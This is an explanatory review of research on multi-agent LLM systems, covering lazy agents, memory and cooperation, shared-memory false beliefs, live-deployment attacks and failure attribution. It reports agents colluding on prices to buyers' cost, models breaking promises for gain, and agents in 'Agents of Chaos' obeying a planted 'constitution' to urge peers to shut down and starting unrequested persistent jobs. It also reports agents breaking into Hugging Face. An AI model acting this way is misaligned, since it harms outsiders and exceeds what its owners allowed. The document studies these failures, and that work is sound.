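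The debaters weren't necessarily slacking. Their answers were highly correlated, so each agent may have done its full share of the work and reached the same conclusion. The paper calls the similarity to human groups structural and doesn't claim that the agents loaf. Incentives to work harder would do little for such a group, but giving each agent a separate assignment might help a lot.

### How training can produce lazy agents

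There is good evidence that some agents contribute almost nothing when developers train them together as a team. Researchers have known about these *lazy agents* in simpler systems since at least 2017. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that when one agent learns something useful, training can discourage a second agent from trying anything, because its early attempts would spoil the first one's results. A reward shared by the whole team also reinforces whatever an idle member was doing when the others succeeded. This resembles Holmström's problem, except that an agent can become idle without wanting anything, because it is the training process that responds to the reward.

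In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in a team where a planning agent breaks a maths problem into steps and a reasoning agent carries them out. Both agents run on the same model, and training rewards them only for the final answer. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of its messages and recording how much the next message changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent's influence had shrunk considerably, and it often returned a blank or copied the plan.

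Part of the cause was that the training formula divided each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns, which was meant to avoid favouring long conversations. If two conversations reached the same right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn in the shorter one got three times the weight. Conversations in which one agent did nothing tended to be shorter, so training reinforced them more strongly.

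Removing the division and prompting agents not to give trivial replies each reduced the laziness without eliminating it. The team solved 75.0% of a standard set of 500 problems before training, 74.4% after it, and 75.6% with the added prompt. These differences are only three to six problems and could be chance. The drop in influence is stronger evidence that one agent had stopped contributing.

An owner can tell a free-riding agent from a lazy one by making the agent's score depend on the shared job and seeing whether it does more, as a free-rider should. If the agent is already busy but keeps duplicating another agent's results, the owner needs to divide the work better.

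### When cooperation harms outsiders

Agents can also cooperate when they are meant to compete. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each bought goods at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. If buyers choose the cheapest seller, competition should push the selling price down towards the wholesale price.

Suppose four sellers pay 10 per item, and buyers want 100 items a round. At a price of 14, each seller supplies 25 items and makes a profit of 100. A seller that charges 13.99 gets all the buyers and makes about 400, but only until the others respond. If undercutting would start a permanent price war, each seller does better by staying at 14 if the chance of another round is at least about 75%. Buyers then pay 400 a round more than they would at a price of 10.

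When the agents had a private channel, one offered in the first round to divide up the market, saying that "a price war just burns everyone's margin." By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

The explicit agreements clearly show collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence. Sellers in a fully competitive market also charge identical prices, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the matched prices were. It also doesn't name the model or give the number of runs. Collusion without messages is still plausible, because in an earlier study that Affonso cites, much simpler learning programs arrived at high prices on their own.

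A seller that keeps its price high contributes to a public good for all the sellers. Each gives up the quick gain from undercutting, and all of them benefit when nobody undercuts. The conditions that sustain helpful cooperation can therefore also sustain a cartel. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents kept contributing when they could see what each member put in, and in the pricing game, public listings let sellers see who was keeping prices high. Training agents to cooperate more readily could make both the shared tests and the price-fixing more likely, unless it also teaches them to consider whom their cooperation affects.

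A promise to cooperate isn't always reliable either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises when they gain by it. In groups of five, they were much less likely to break a promise when that would hurt both themselves and the group, with average rates across six games from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Most broken promises are therefore probably responses to the payoffs rather than simple mistakes.

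In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic presents this as a failure of conformity. If agents always make the same choice, either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, so similar agents should find cooperation easy to sustain. But if one of them finds a reason to defect, the others are likely to find it too.

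A known final round would give agents a reason to defect. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Anthropic doesn't say when its agents defected or whether they knew how long the game would last, so it isn't clear whether they were reasoning about the end or copying one another.

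## What do memory, tools and a long life change?

Suppose the shop's three agents stay for a year instead of a week. By spring, the bug agent knows which colleague writes careful tests, and all three know where to leave notes. But they may also be relying on a false claim that somebody wrote down in January, or refusing to help a colleague because of one broken promise. With tools, an agent can run a test to check what a colleague told it, but it can also delete a file that the colleague needs.

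### What memory makes possible

Repeated-game theory predicts that memory can sustain cooperation between agents that keep meeting, but in a large network two agents may rarely meet twice. A *reputation*, meaning a record of past conduct that other agents can see, can make up for this. In the dilemma over writing tests, an agent gains 0.5 by holding back once, and then loses 1 in every later round with a partner that no longer trusts it. Suppose it meets one of 20 partners at random each round, and there is a probability $\delta$ of another round. If only the cheated partner remembers, the agent's expected future loss is

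$$\frac{\delta}{20\,(1-\delta)}.$$

Contributing is worthwhile only if this loss is at least 0.5, which requires $\delta$ to be about 0.91 or more. If all 20 partners see the record and stop contributing, the loss is 20 times as large, so a $\delta$ of 1/3 is enough. A mistaken entry in a shared record does correspondingly more harm to the agent it concerns.

Memory also lets agents keep conventions, such as who may use the test server first, and build specialised knowledge. An agent that has repaired the payments code five times should be faster the sixth time, if it can still read its notes.

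### When more history means less cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds agents could see. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. The prompt said that another round was very likely, typically with a probability of 99%, and told the agents to maximise their long-term rewards. It also listed every player's moves from the last 0 to 80 rounds. The study covered seven open models, including these:

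| Game and model | Cooperation with no history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |

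A short history usually raised cooperation sharply, as the theory predicts. Lengthening it further reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, the researchers report, cooperation stayed at 95% or above whenever some history was visible. With 80 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in one game and hardly at all in another, so no single memory length suits a model in every situation.

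One likely reason for the decline is that an isolated defection stays visible for longer. If somebody defects by accident in a share $e$ of rounds, the chance that the last $h$ rounds include at least one defection is

$$1 - (1-e)^h.$$

With $e = 2\%$, this is 4% for two rounds and 80% for 80 rounds. An agent that can see 80 rounds and retaliates whenever it sees a defection will therefore retaliate most of the time, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record.

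Liu and colleagues tested whether the problem was the content of the history or just its length. They replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, even though the prompt still listed 80 rounds, which is good evidence that the content mattered. Falsifying records would be a poor remedy for the shop, though, because an agent would keep trusting a partner that kept cheating.

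Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it had to reason before choosing and 100% of the time when it only stated its choice. The researchers picked the game with the strongest effect for each model, so the typical effect is smaller.

The kind of reasoning may matter too. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning about later rounds of the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens rather than to think ahead. Testing it against a partner that always defects would help to show which it learned.

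Memory had an even stronger effect in a larger group. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a two-dimensional map, where they played the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever was nearby. At each step, an agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move. It could see what its neighbours were currently doing and up to three past interactions with each of them. In some runs, the prompt also gave each agent scores for personality traits such as agreeableness.

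| Past interactions visible with each neighbour | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

When the agents had personalities and remembered three interactions, they scattered across the map and nearly all defected. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few suspicious or disagreeable agents started the distrust and that memory let it persist. The software also reversed 3% of choices at random, so even a group of generous agents would have had some defections to remember.

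Agents with no memory cooperated most in this experiment, whereas in *The Memory Curse* they usually cooperated little. The results may differ because agents on the map could see who was defecting at that moment and walk away, so they had less need to remember their partners.

In both experiments, the prompt includes a complete log of moves, but a persistent agent normally works from condensed notes that it or its software wrote. Those notes might omit an accidental defection from months ago, or reduce it to "don't trust this partner" without the circumstances. Neither experiment tests which is more likely.

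### False beliefs that outlast their source

A false belief can do more damage in a shared memory than in one agent's own notes, because every agent may read it and repeat it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared memory for six rounds. The agents read different sources and proposed claims, and a rule decided which claims entered the memory. Another agent then answered questions using only this memory. When the memory held a false claim and nothing contradicting it, this agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time.

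That agent had nowhere else to look, so the figure doesn't show that agents are unusually gullible. It does show how much depends on the rule for letting claims in. These are the results for teams running on Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four models tested:

| A claim enters the store if... | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| An agent proposes it | 100% | 100% |
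| At least one source supports it and none contradicts it | 67% | 53% |
| A language model approves it | 47% | 44% |
| At least two sources support it that aren't near-copies | 25% | 11% |
| An authoritative source supports it and none contradicts it | 12% | 35% |

Only the rule about authoritative sources kept out most false claims while admitting a larger share of the true ones. But a false claim labeled "authoritative" can get through. The rule also failed completely in scenarios where agents had to combine a background fact with later information.

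Counting how many agents support a claim works badly because agents repeat what they read. Suppose the library agent writes that a payments component has passed a security review. The feature agent reads this and rewords it in a new entry. A third agent then finds two entries that agree, even though at most one review, and perhaps none, took place. Software that removes duplicates doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues tried one such system, Mem0, and about as many teams had a false belief in the store as before.

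Agents with a search tool can look beyond the store, but this helps only if the pages they find are independent of the original claim. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, tested this with 540 invented claims and ten models. A few agents had instructions to promote a claim in messages and in articles on a simulated web. In each round, the other agents searched that web, exchanged messages, updated their private memories and published an article if they accepted the claim. In the worst setting, 96% of the other agents ended up accepting the claim.

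Acceptance of the false claims barely fell when the fabricators stopped, because their articles stayed online and the other agents kept their memories. It also stayed high in a version where only the fabricators published, so it didn't depend on believers writing new articles. Corrections helped more than general warnings. In one comparison, interventions cut acceptance from 84% to 28%, but none eliminated the false beliefs.

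This test is hard partly because, when somebody invents a fact, there may be no page that corrects it. Agents working on code can often check a claim more reliably by running the component's tests instead of searching for another page that supports the claim. Entries in the shop's shared notes would therefore be more useful if they included the tests that support them, so that later agents could rerun them.

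Memory doesn't always preserve an error. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) examined how social pressure creates false memories in 13 models. GPT-5 shifted to the group's false version 31% of the time in the short term but under 2% in the long term. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 models were more likely to keep the false version long term.

### Six agents in a live laboratory

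Games and simulated webs leave out most of what a persistent agent can do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat, their own files and the ability to run commands on a computer. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores memory and operating instructions in files the agents can edit. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The study describes eleven main cases, plus five in which an attack or test didn't go as the researchers expected.

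In the most helpful case, a researcher prompted an agent called Doug to teach another agent, Mira, how to download research papers, which Doug had learned to do with some human help. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's computer had no browser and the website blocked automated downloads. Mira noticed that the file it had received was suspiciously small, worked out why and asked for alternatives. Doug then suggested a different address, which worked. Doug could teach from earlier experience, and Mira could use its tools to check the advice immediately. The paired coding agents in CooperBench had no such way to check what a partner told them.

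Doug also warned Mira about a researcher who had asked both agents to move a file. Doug had refused, but Mira had complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug pointed out that the researcher seemed to be probing their systems. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues couldn't find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it after the conversation ended. If an agent adopts a rule in conversation and doesn't save it, other agents may rely on a promise it no longer remembers.

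In another case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, and each was reassured that the other agreed. But both had checked it by asking the chat account that the email said was compromised, so if the email had been true, both would have wrongly rejected it.

Memory and tools contributed more directly to the harmful cases:

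- A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions. Ash initially refused about half the time but complied after the researcher reworded them. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and it shared the link with another agent without anyone asking. The link in memory carried the researcher's influence into later sessions.
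- A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. They continued for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. Flux also set up a scheduled job, with no end date, to check for new messages. Without that tool, the exchange would have left nothing running on the owner's computer.
- Ash posted a description of how it had tried to protect a researcher's secret by deleting an email. An agent outside the laboratory then put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing a password. In fact, the researcher had asked for the deletion, and the email was still on the server. This is how a mistaken entry can enter a reputation system.

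Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures are possible, and a study like theirs can't show how common they are. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The researchers also changed their attacks in response to refusals and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people contact an agent directly.

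Without a control group, it is also hard to say whether memory made the agents safer overall. The constitution case suggests that memory can prolong an attack, but in another case, more memory might have prevented one. A researcher changed his display name to impersonate Ash's owner. He failed in a channel where Ash had already seen him, then succeeded in a new private channel where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. To measure the effect of memory, researchers would have to repeat the same attacks on matched agents with and without it.

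The six agents also rarely started work unless a person prompted them, so the study gives little evidence about networks that run without human direction.

### A town of 100 agents

Some long-running experiments measure results for a whole population instead of collecting individual cases. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and kept notes. Some also owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. The software accounted for every rupee. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and lasted two simulated weeks.

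To see how far extra demand would spread, the researchers compared runs with few tourists to runs with many.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per simulated hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue, in rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per business that made a sale | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
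| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items that changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

The agents were good at individual transactions, and about 96% of their attempts to use the economic tools succeeded. But wages hardly changed when revenue more than quadrupled, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners tried to change a price only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 tool uses.

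In a market, rising prices and wages normally signal where people want more goods or workers. Prices and wages rarely rose in this town, so its agents could complete each sale correctly without adjusting to one another. This is limited evidence of a failure, because many human owners would also leave their menus and wages alone for two weeks. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were partly sticky by design, and they didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the result.

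The agents also had little chance to negotiate. With Qwen3.8-27B, 97% of invitations to talk failed, mainly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The researchers chose that limit, so the failures are weak evidence about the agents' social skills. But the agents received the same error message thousands of times without measurably shifting away from the invitation tool, which shows that an agent can get accurate feedback from a tool and still not change what it does.

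Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents had spent 3% to 4% of it, while households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, while switching to another model, gpt-oss-20b, changed every outcome the researchers measured. The memory comparison used only six matched pairs of runs, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Memory may also matter less when agents mostly buy at listed prices than when they must decide whether to trust a particular partner, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

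Longer runs changed one of the study's main conclusions. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was nearly the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation averaged 0.83 in four 12-week runs and was 0.75 in a single 26-week run, so the ranking did change, but too slowly for a two-week experiment to show.

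## How are these failures studied, and how far can the results be trusted?

The length of a run can change a study's conclusion, as it did in the simulated town, and so can other choices of method. The table compares the eight main methods behind the findings so far.

| Method | What researchers vary | What they measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Assumptions about goals, information and channels | The best result that agents could achieve | Real agents may not meet the assumptions |
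| Economic games | Payoffs, number of rounds, what agents can see | How often agents contribute, defect or punish | The prompt states payoffs that real work leaves vague |
| Benchmarks with a solo baseline | One agent or several on the same tasks | The coordination gap | The team and the lone agent may use different budgets |
| Matched-budget comparisons | How the agents are organised | Success with the same resources | Equal tokens can still mean unequal time, money or tool use |
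| Annotation of traces | Usually nothing | How often each kind of failure occurs | A common failure may not be what ruined the result |
| Population simulations | The network, the agents' memory, the starting conditions | Cascades, prices, inequality | The rules of the simulated world may produce the result |
| Live deployments | Requests and attacks | What agents do with real tools | Few cases and usually no control group |
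| Incident investigations | Nothing | What happened in one event | Investigators start from a failure, so they can't tell how common it is |

Suppose the shop's owner finds that three agents close fewer issues than one. A formal model can prove that agents with separate information must lose some performance, but only an experiment can measure how much these agents lose. The experiment compares them with a single agent and gives both setups the same token budget, so that a shortage of tokens can't explain the difference. Researchers can also use a game to test whether the agents respond to incentives.

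Annotated traces can suggest what to fix, but a failure that is common in bad runs may be just as common in good ones, as reasoning errors were in Pitre and colleagues' debates. Sun and colleagues changed the agents' instructions and measured the effect, which gives better evidence of cause.

Live deployments such as *Agents of Chaos* and investigations of real incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on an attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. One incident can't show how often agents would do this, or whether a different model would have behaved the same way.

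### Predicting a cascade from a single agent

Simulating a whole population takes a lot of computing, and it can be hard to tell why the population behaved as it did. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, from November 2026, instead measures how one agent responds to its contacts and uses that to calculate what a network of such agents will do.

The researchers built networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A randomly chosen fraction of the agents, the *seeds*, began by sharing a political post, such as a statement that everybody should have the right to own a gun. Whenever more of an agent's contacts had shared the post, the software prompted the agent to decide whether to share it too, giving it the number of contacts who had shared the post and its total number of contacts. A cascade ended when no new agents shared the post in a round.

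To measure a single agent's behavior, the researchers asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts $k$ and number of sharing contacts $m$. The proportion of yes answers is $f(m,k)$. This took about two million queries per post.

An agent that declines gets another chance when another contact shares. By the time $m$ contacts have shared, the probability that it has shared too is

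$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr).$$

If an agent has a 20% chance of sharing when one contact has shared and a 50% chance when two have, the probability that it has shared by the second request is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 60%.

The next step is a *mean-field* calculation, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with average ones. Let $q$ be the probability that a contact, reached by following a random link, ends up sharing. The contact may be a seed, with probability $\rho$, or it may share because of its own other contacts. So

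$$q = \rho + (1-\rho)\sum_k w_k\,A_k(q),$$

where $w_k$ is the probability that the contact has $k$ contacts of its own. $A_k(q)$ is its probability of sharing when each of its other $k-1$ contacts shares with probability $q$, and it comes from $F$. Because $q$ appears on both sides, a computer starts at zero and repeats the calculation until $q$ stops changing. The final value gives the share of the whole network that the cascade reaches.

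The researchers used this to predict how far each post would spread from a given share of seeds, and the *tipping point* at which a cascade reaches at least half the network. They then ran full simulations with four posts on three kinds of network. The predictions closely matched the simulations, although one post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Earlier studies measured how agents responded in a group where every agent had the same number of contacts, and applied that one response to everyone. But the fraction of contacts who had shared a post did not by itself determine how often these agents shared it. They shared at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 contacts had, and between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had.

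The gun post shows how averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts can hide a cascade. Suppose each agent has three contacts, so every new sharer exposes two more agents. Agents with one sharer among their three contacts shared this post 82% of the time, so each sharer produces $2 \times 0.82 = 1.64$ new ones on average, and the cascade grows. The averaged sharing rate when a third of an agent's contacts have shared is only 45%. That gives 0.9 new sharers for each existing one, which predicts that the cascade will die out. On the sparsest real test network, using the average underestimated the final reach by up to 50 percentage points.

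For the other three posts, averaging made the cascades look too large. Agents with many contacts needed a smaller fraction of those contacts to share a post before sharing it themselves, and the average gave these rare agents too much weight. On the most uneven network, 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but they accounted for 94% of the average. Weighting the average by how many agents had each number of contacts didn't remove the error. No fixed correction would work either, because the direction of the error depends on the post.

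The close match between prediction and behavior was almost guaranteed. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so researchers could measure their responses completely. The more useful finding is that the prediction can fail badly when the measurement leaves out something the agents respond to. To predict persistent agents, researchers would also have to measure how they respond to their history and to who is asking. The study used only one model and one prompt.

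### Who gets the blame?

After a group fails, its owner usually wants to know which agent or step to fix. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, used the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. They applied it to crashes and other extreme events in simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network.

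The method starts by replacing every action with a safe alternative, then restores the real actions one at a time. An action's share of the blame is the rise in risk when it returns, averaged over every possible order:

$$\phi(a) = \text{average of }\bigl[v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the set of actions already restored and $v$ is the resulting risk.

Suppose the feature agent switches off a slow safety check on Monday, and the library agent installs a faulty component on Tuesday. The shop goes down for ten hours. The faulty component alone would have caused two hours of downtime, and switching off the check alone would have caused none. The library agent's action adds two hours if counted first and ten if counted second, so its share is the average, six hours. The feature agent's action adds zero or eight, so its share is four.

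Other definitions assign blame differently. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the earliest *decisive error*, a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. If the owner counts any outage over five hours as a failure, correcting either action would have prevented the failure, so the feature agent takes all the blame because it acted first. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. By that definition, the library agent is to blame for its action on Tuesday.

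Tang and colleagues tested their Shapley scores by replacing the ten most blamed actions with safe ones and rerunning the simulation. In the market simulation with GPT-4o mini, this cut the risk by 60%. Replacing ten actions chosen by asking a language model who was to blame cut it by about 5%. The Shapley scores did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and simulation, but the test favours them because the method calculates them from the same kind of replacement. The method also requires thousands of reruns and a known safe alternative to each action, which would be hard to arrange after a real incident.

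They also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. The evidence for this is weak in the social network, where the Gini coefficient of the agents' blame was 0.33 to 0.40, and even scores drawn at random from a bell curve would give about 0.39. Blame was more concentrated in the simulated economy, at 0.46 to 0.61. Each combination was run only five times, and all the runs used fairly old models.

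When rerunning the system isn't practical, its owner can ask a language model to read the trace and name the agent and step at fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on this task, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Failed traces | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
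| Chen and colleagues, complete traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, about 9 steps per trace | 63 | 57% to 67% | 43% to 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, about 29 steps per trace | 28 | 57% to 82% | 25% to 39% |

The last two trace counts are inferred from the published percentages. With 28 traces, Opus 5's score of 36% for finding the right step is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 55%. The newer models seem better than those of 2025, but the tests differ too much to measure the improvement.

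A judge is more accurate when it has more information. When Chen and colleagues hid what each agent had been told and details of the system's setup, accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting the judge rerun parts of the task raised accuracy on steps from 30% to 33%. These scores assume that the judge is given the right answer to the original task, which an owner often doesn't have.

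People find the job hard too. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on 184 traces and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Agreement among Chen and colleagues' annotators was initially 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports agreement of 0.88 on a similar scale for annotators using MAST to label kinds of failure.

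*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that tests with one correct label make models look worse than they are, because a failure can have several valid causes. The shop's outage supports this, since fixing either action would have shortened it. Sampling a model several times can reveal more of these causes, but it also gives the model more chances to guess right. A list of possible causes is most useful to an owner if somebody then tries the proposed fixes.

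### Unequal budgets and empty messages

Unequal budgets mainly weaken claims that teams do better than a single agent, such as the 81% gain on financial questions. To test such a claim fairly, researchers need to give the single agent at least as many tokens, tool calls and attempts as the team.

Even then, a gain doesn't show that the agents learned anything from one another. *PACE* reports a hidden-profile experiment in which five agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, chose among four candidates. Debating agents chose correctly 18% of the time, while a vote among 30 independent answers, which used almost as many tokens, was right 1% of the time.

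The experiment also included a placebo, in which agents received messages from debates about other questions. These agents were right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The real messages therefore did no better than irrelevant ones, and the debate probably beat the vote because reading almost anything moved some agents away from the wrong candidate. The placebo used 48% more tokens than the real debate, so the comparison is imperfect. More studies of communication should include a placebo, ideally one as long as the real messages.

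### Copies, prompts and judges

Many of the experiments on cooperation, herding and large teams filled each group with copies of one model. This makes them less reliable for predicting how networks behave when agents have different owners and may run on different models. The experiments could overestimate or underestimate how well such networks coordinate, since similarity can help or harm coordination. Researchers could run the same task with one, three and five of ten agents on a second model to see when the group's behaviour changes. The cascade method could help predict that change if researchers first measured each model's response separately.

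Prompt wording matters most for claims about what agents are inclined to do, such as how readily they contribute to a public good. Even small changes can have an effect. In the cascade study, more of an agent's contacts usually had to share "Migration must be stopped" than "Migration must be limited" before the agent shared it too. Researchers could write several versions of a prompt in advance, test them all and include the differences in results in the margin of error.

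When a language model labels the traces, its mistakes can create a difference between teams and lone agents. If a share $p$ of runs contain a certain failure, and the judge flags a share $s$ of those runs and a share $b$ of the others, the reported rate is

$$ps + (1-p)\,b.$$

Suppose 10% of solo runs and 10% of team runs contain the failure, and the judge catches 80% of those. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the solo runs without the failure and 15% of the team runs without it, perhaps because team transcripts are longer, the measured failure rates will be 12.5% for solo runs and 21.5% for team runs. Teams will appear to fail more often even though the true rates are equal.

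This could make figures such as the failure rates in debates and the ethics scores of simulated firms unreliable, although Shen and colleagues checked their ethics scores against human ratings. Albayaydh and colleagues report that people confirmed only 69% of the failures that an automatic evaluator identified in ToolEmu, an earlier test of agent safety. If people labeled a random sample of both solo and team runs, researchers could estimate $s$ and $b$ for each and correct the rates. Researchers don't need a judge when a program can check the result.

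### Short runs, small samples and older models

Many experiments on memory and trust last between ten and a few hundred rounds of a single uninterrupted game, so they are weak evidence about agents that keep their own notes for months. A better test would take two matched groups of agents through many separate tasks, with one group keeping its notes throughout and the other losing them after each task. Measuring both groups repeatedly would show whether any difference between them grows or fades.

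Small samples mostly weaken rankings of similar designs and precise thresholds, such as the 45% rule for when to add agents. If two arrangements each succeed about half the time, researchers need about 390 separate tasks for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. Giving both arrangements the same tasks might halve that number. Kim and colleagues used far fewer, with 20 tasks per software benchmark. Of the 53 team gains that disappeared in the *PACE* audit, only 15 had clearly exceeded chance originally.

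Running more tasks doesn't make a result reliable if the tests that grade them are wrong. Albayaydh and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems, in which one agent's score fell from 12.5% to about 4% after corrections for leaked solutions and weak tests. In later work, stronger tests changed between 25% and 41% of leaderboard rankings. Researchers should therefore inspect a sample of passes as well as failures, especially when a team of agents scores only slightly higher than a single agent.

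Newer models can make even a careful result out of date. Albayaydh and colleagues' 2026 review repeats a 2025 finding that the best agents succeed less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people over four hours. METR, which produced that finding, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of tasks that take people at least 16 hours.

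Greater ability doesn't affect every coordination problem equally. Newer Claude models nearly closed the ethics gap in Shen and colleagues' consultancy, but not the coordination gap on CooperBench. To find out which problems remain, researchers would need to run old and new models on the same tasks, alone and in teams. They would also need to keep the prompts and software the same, because a change in either could explain a different result.
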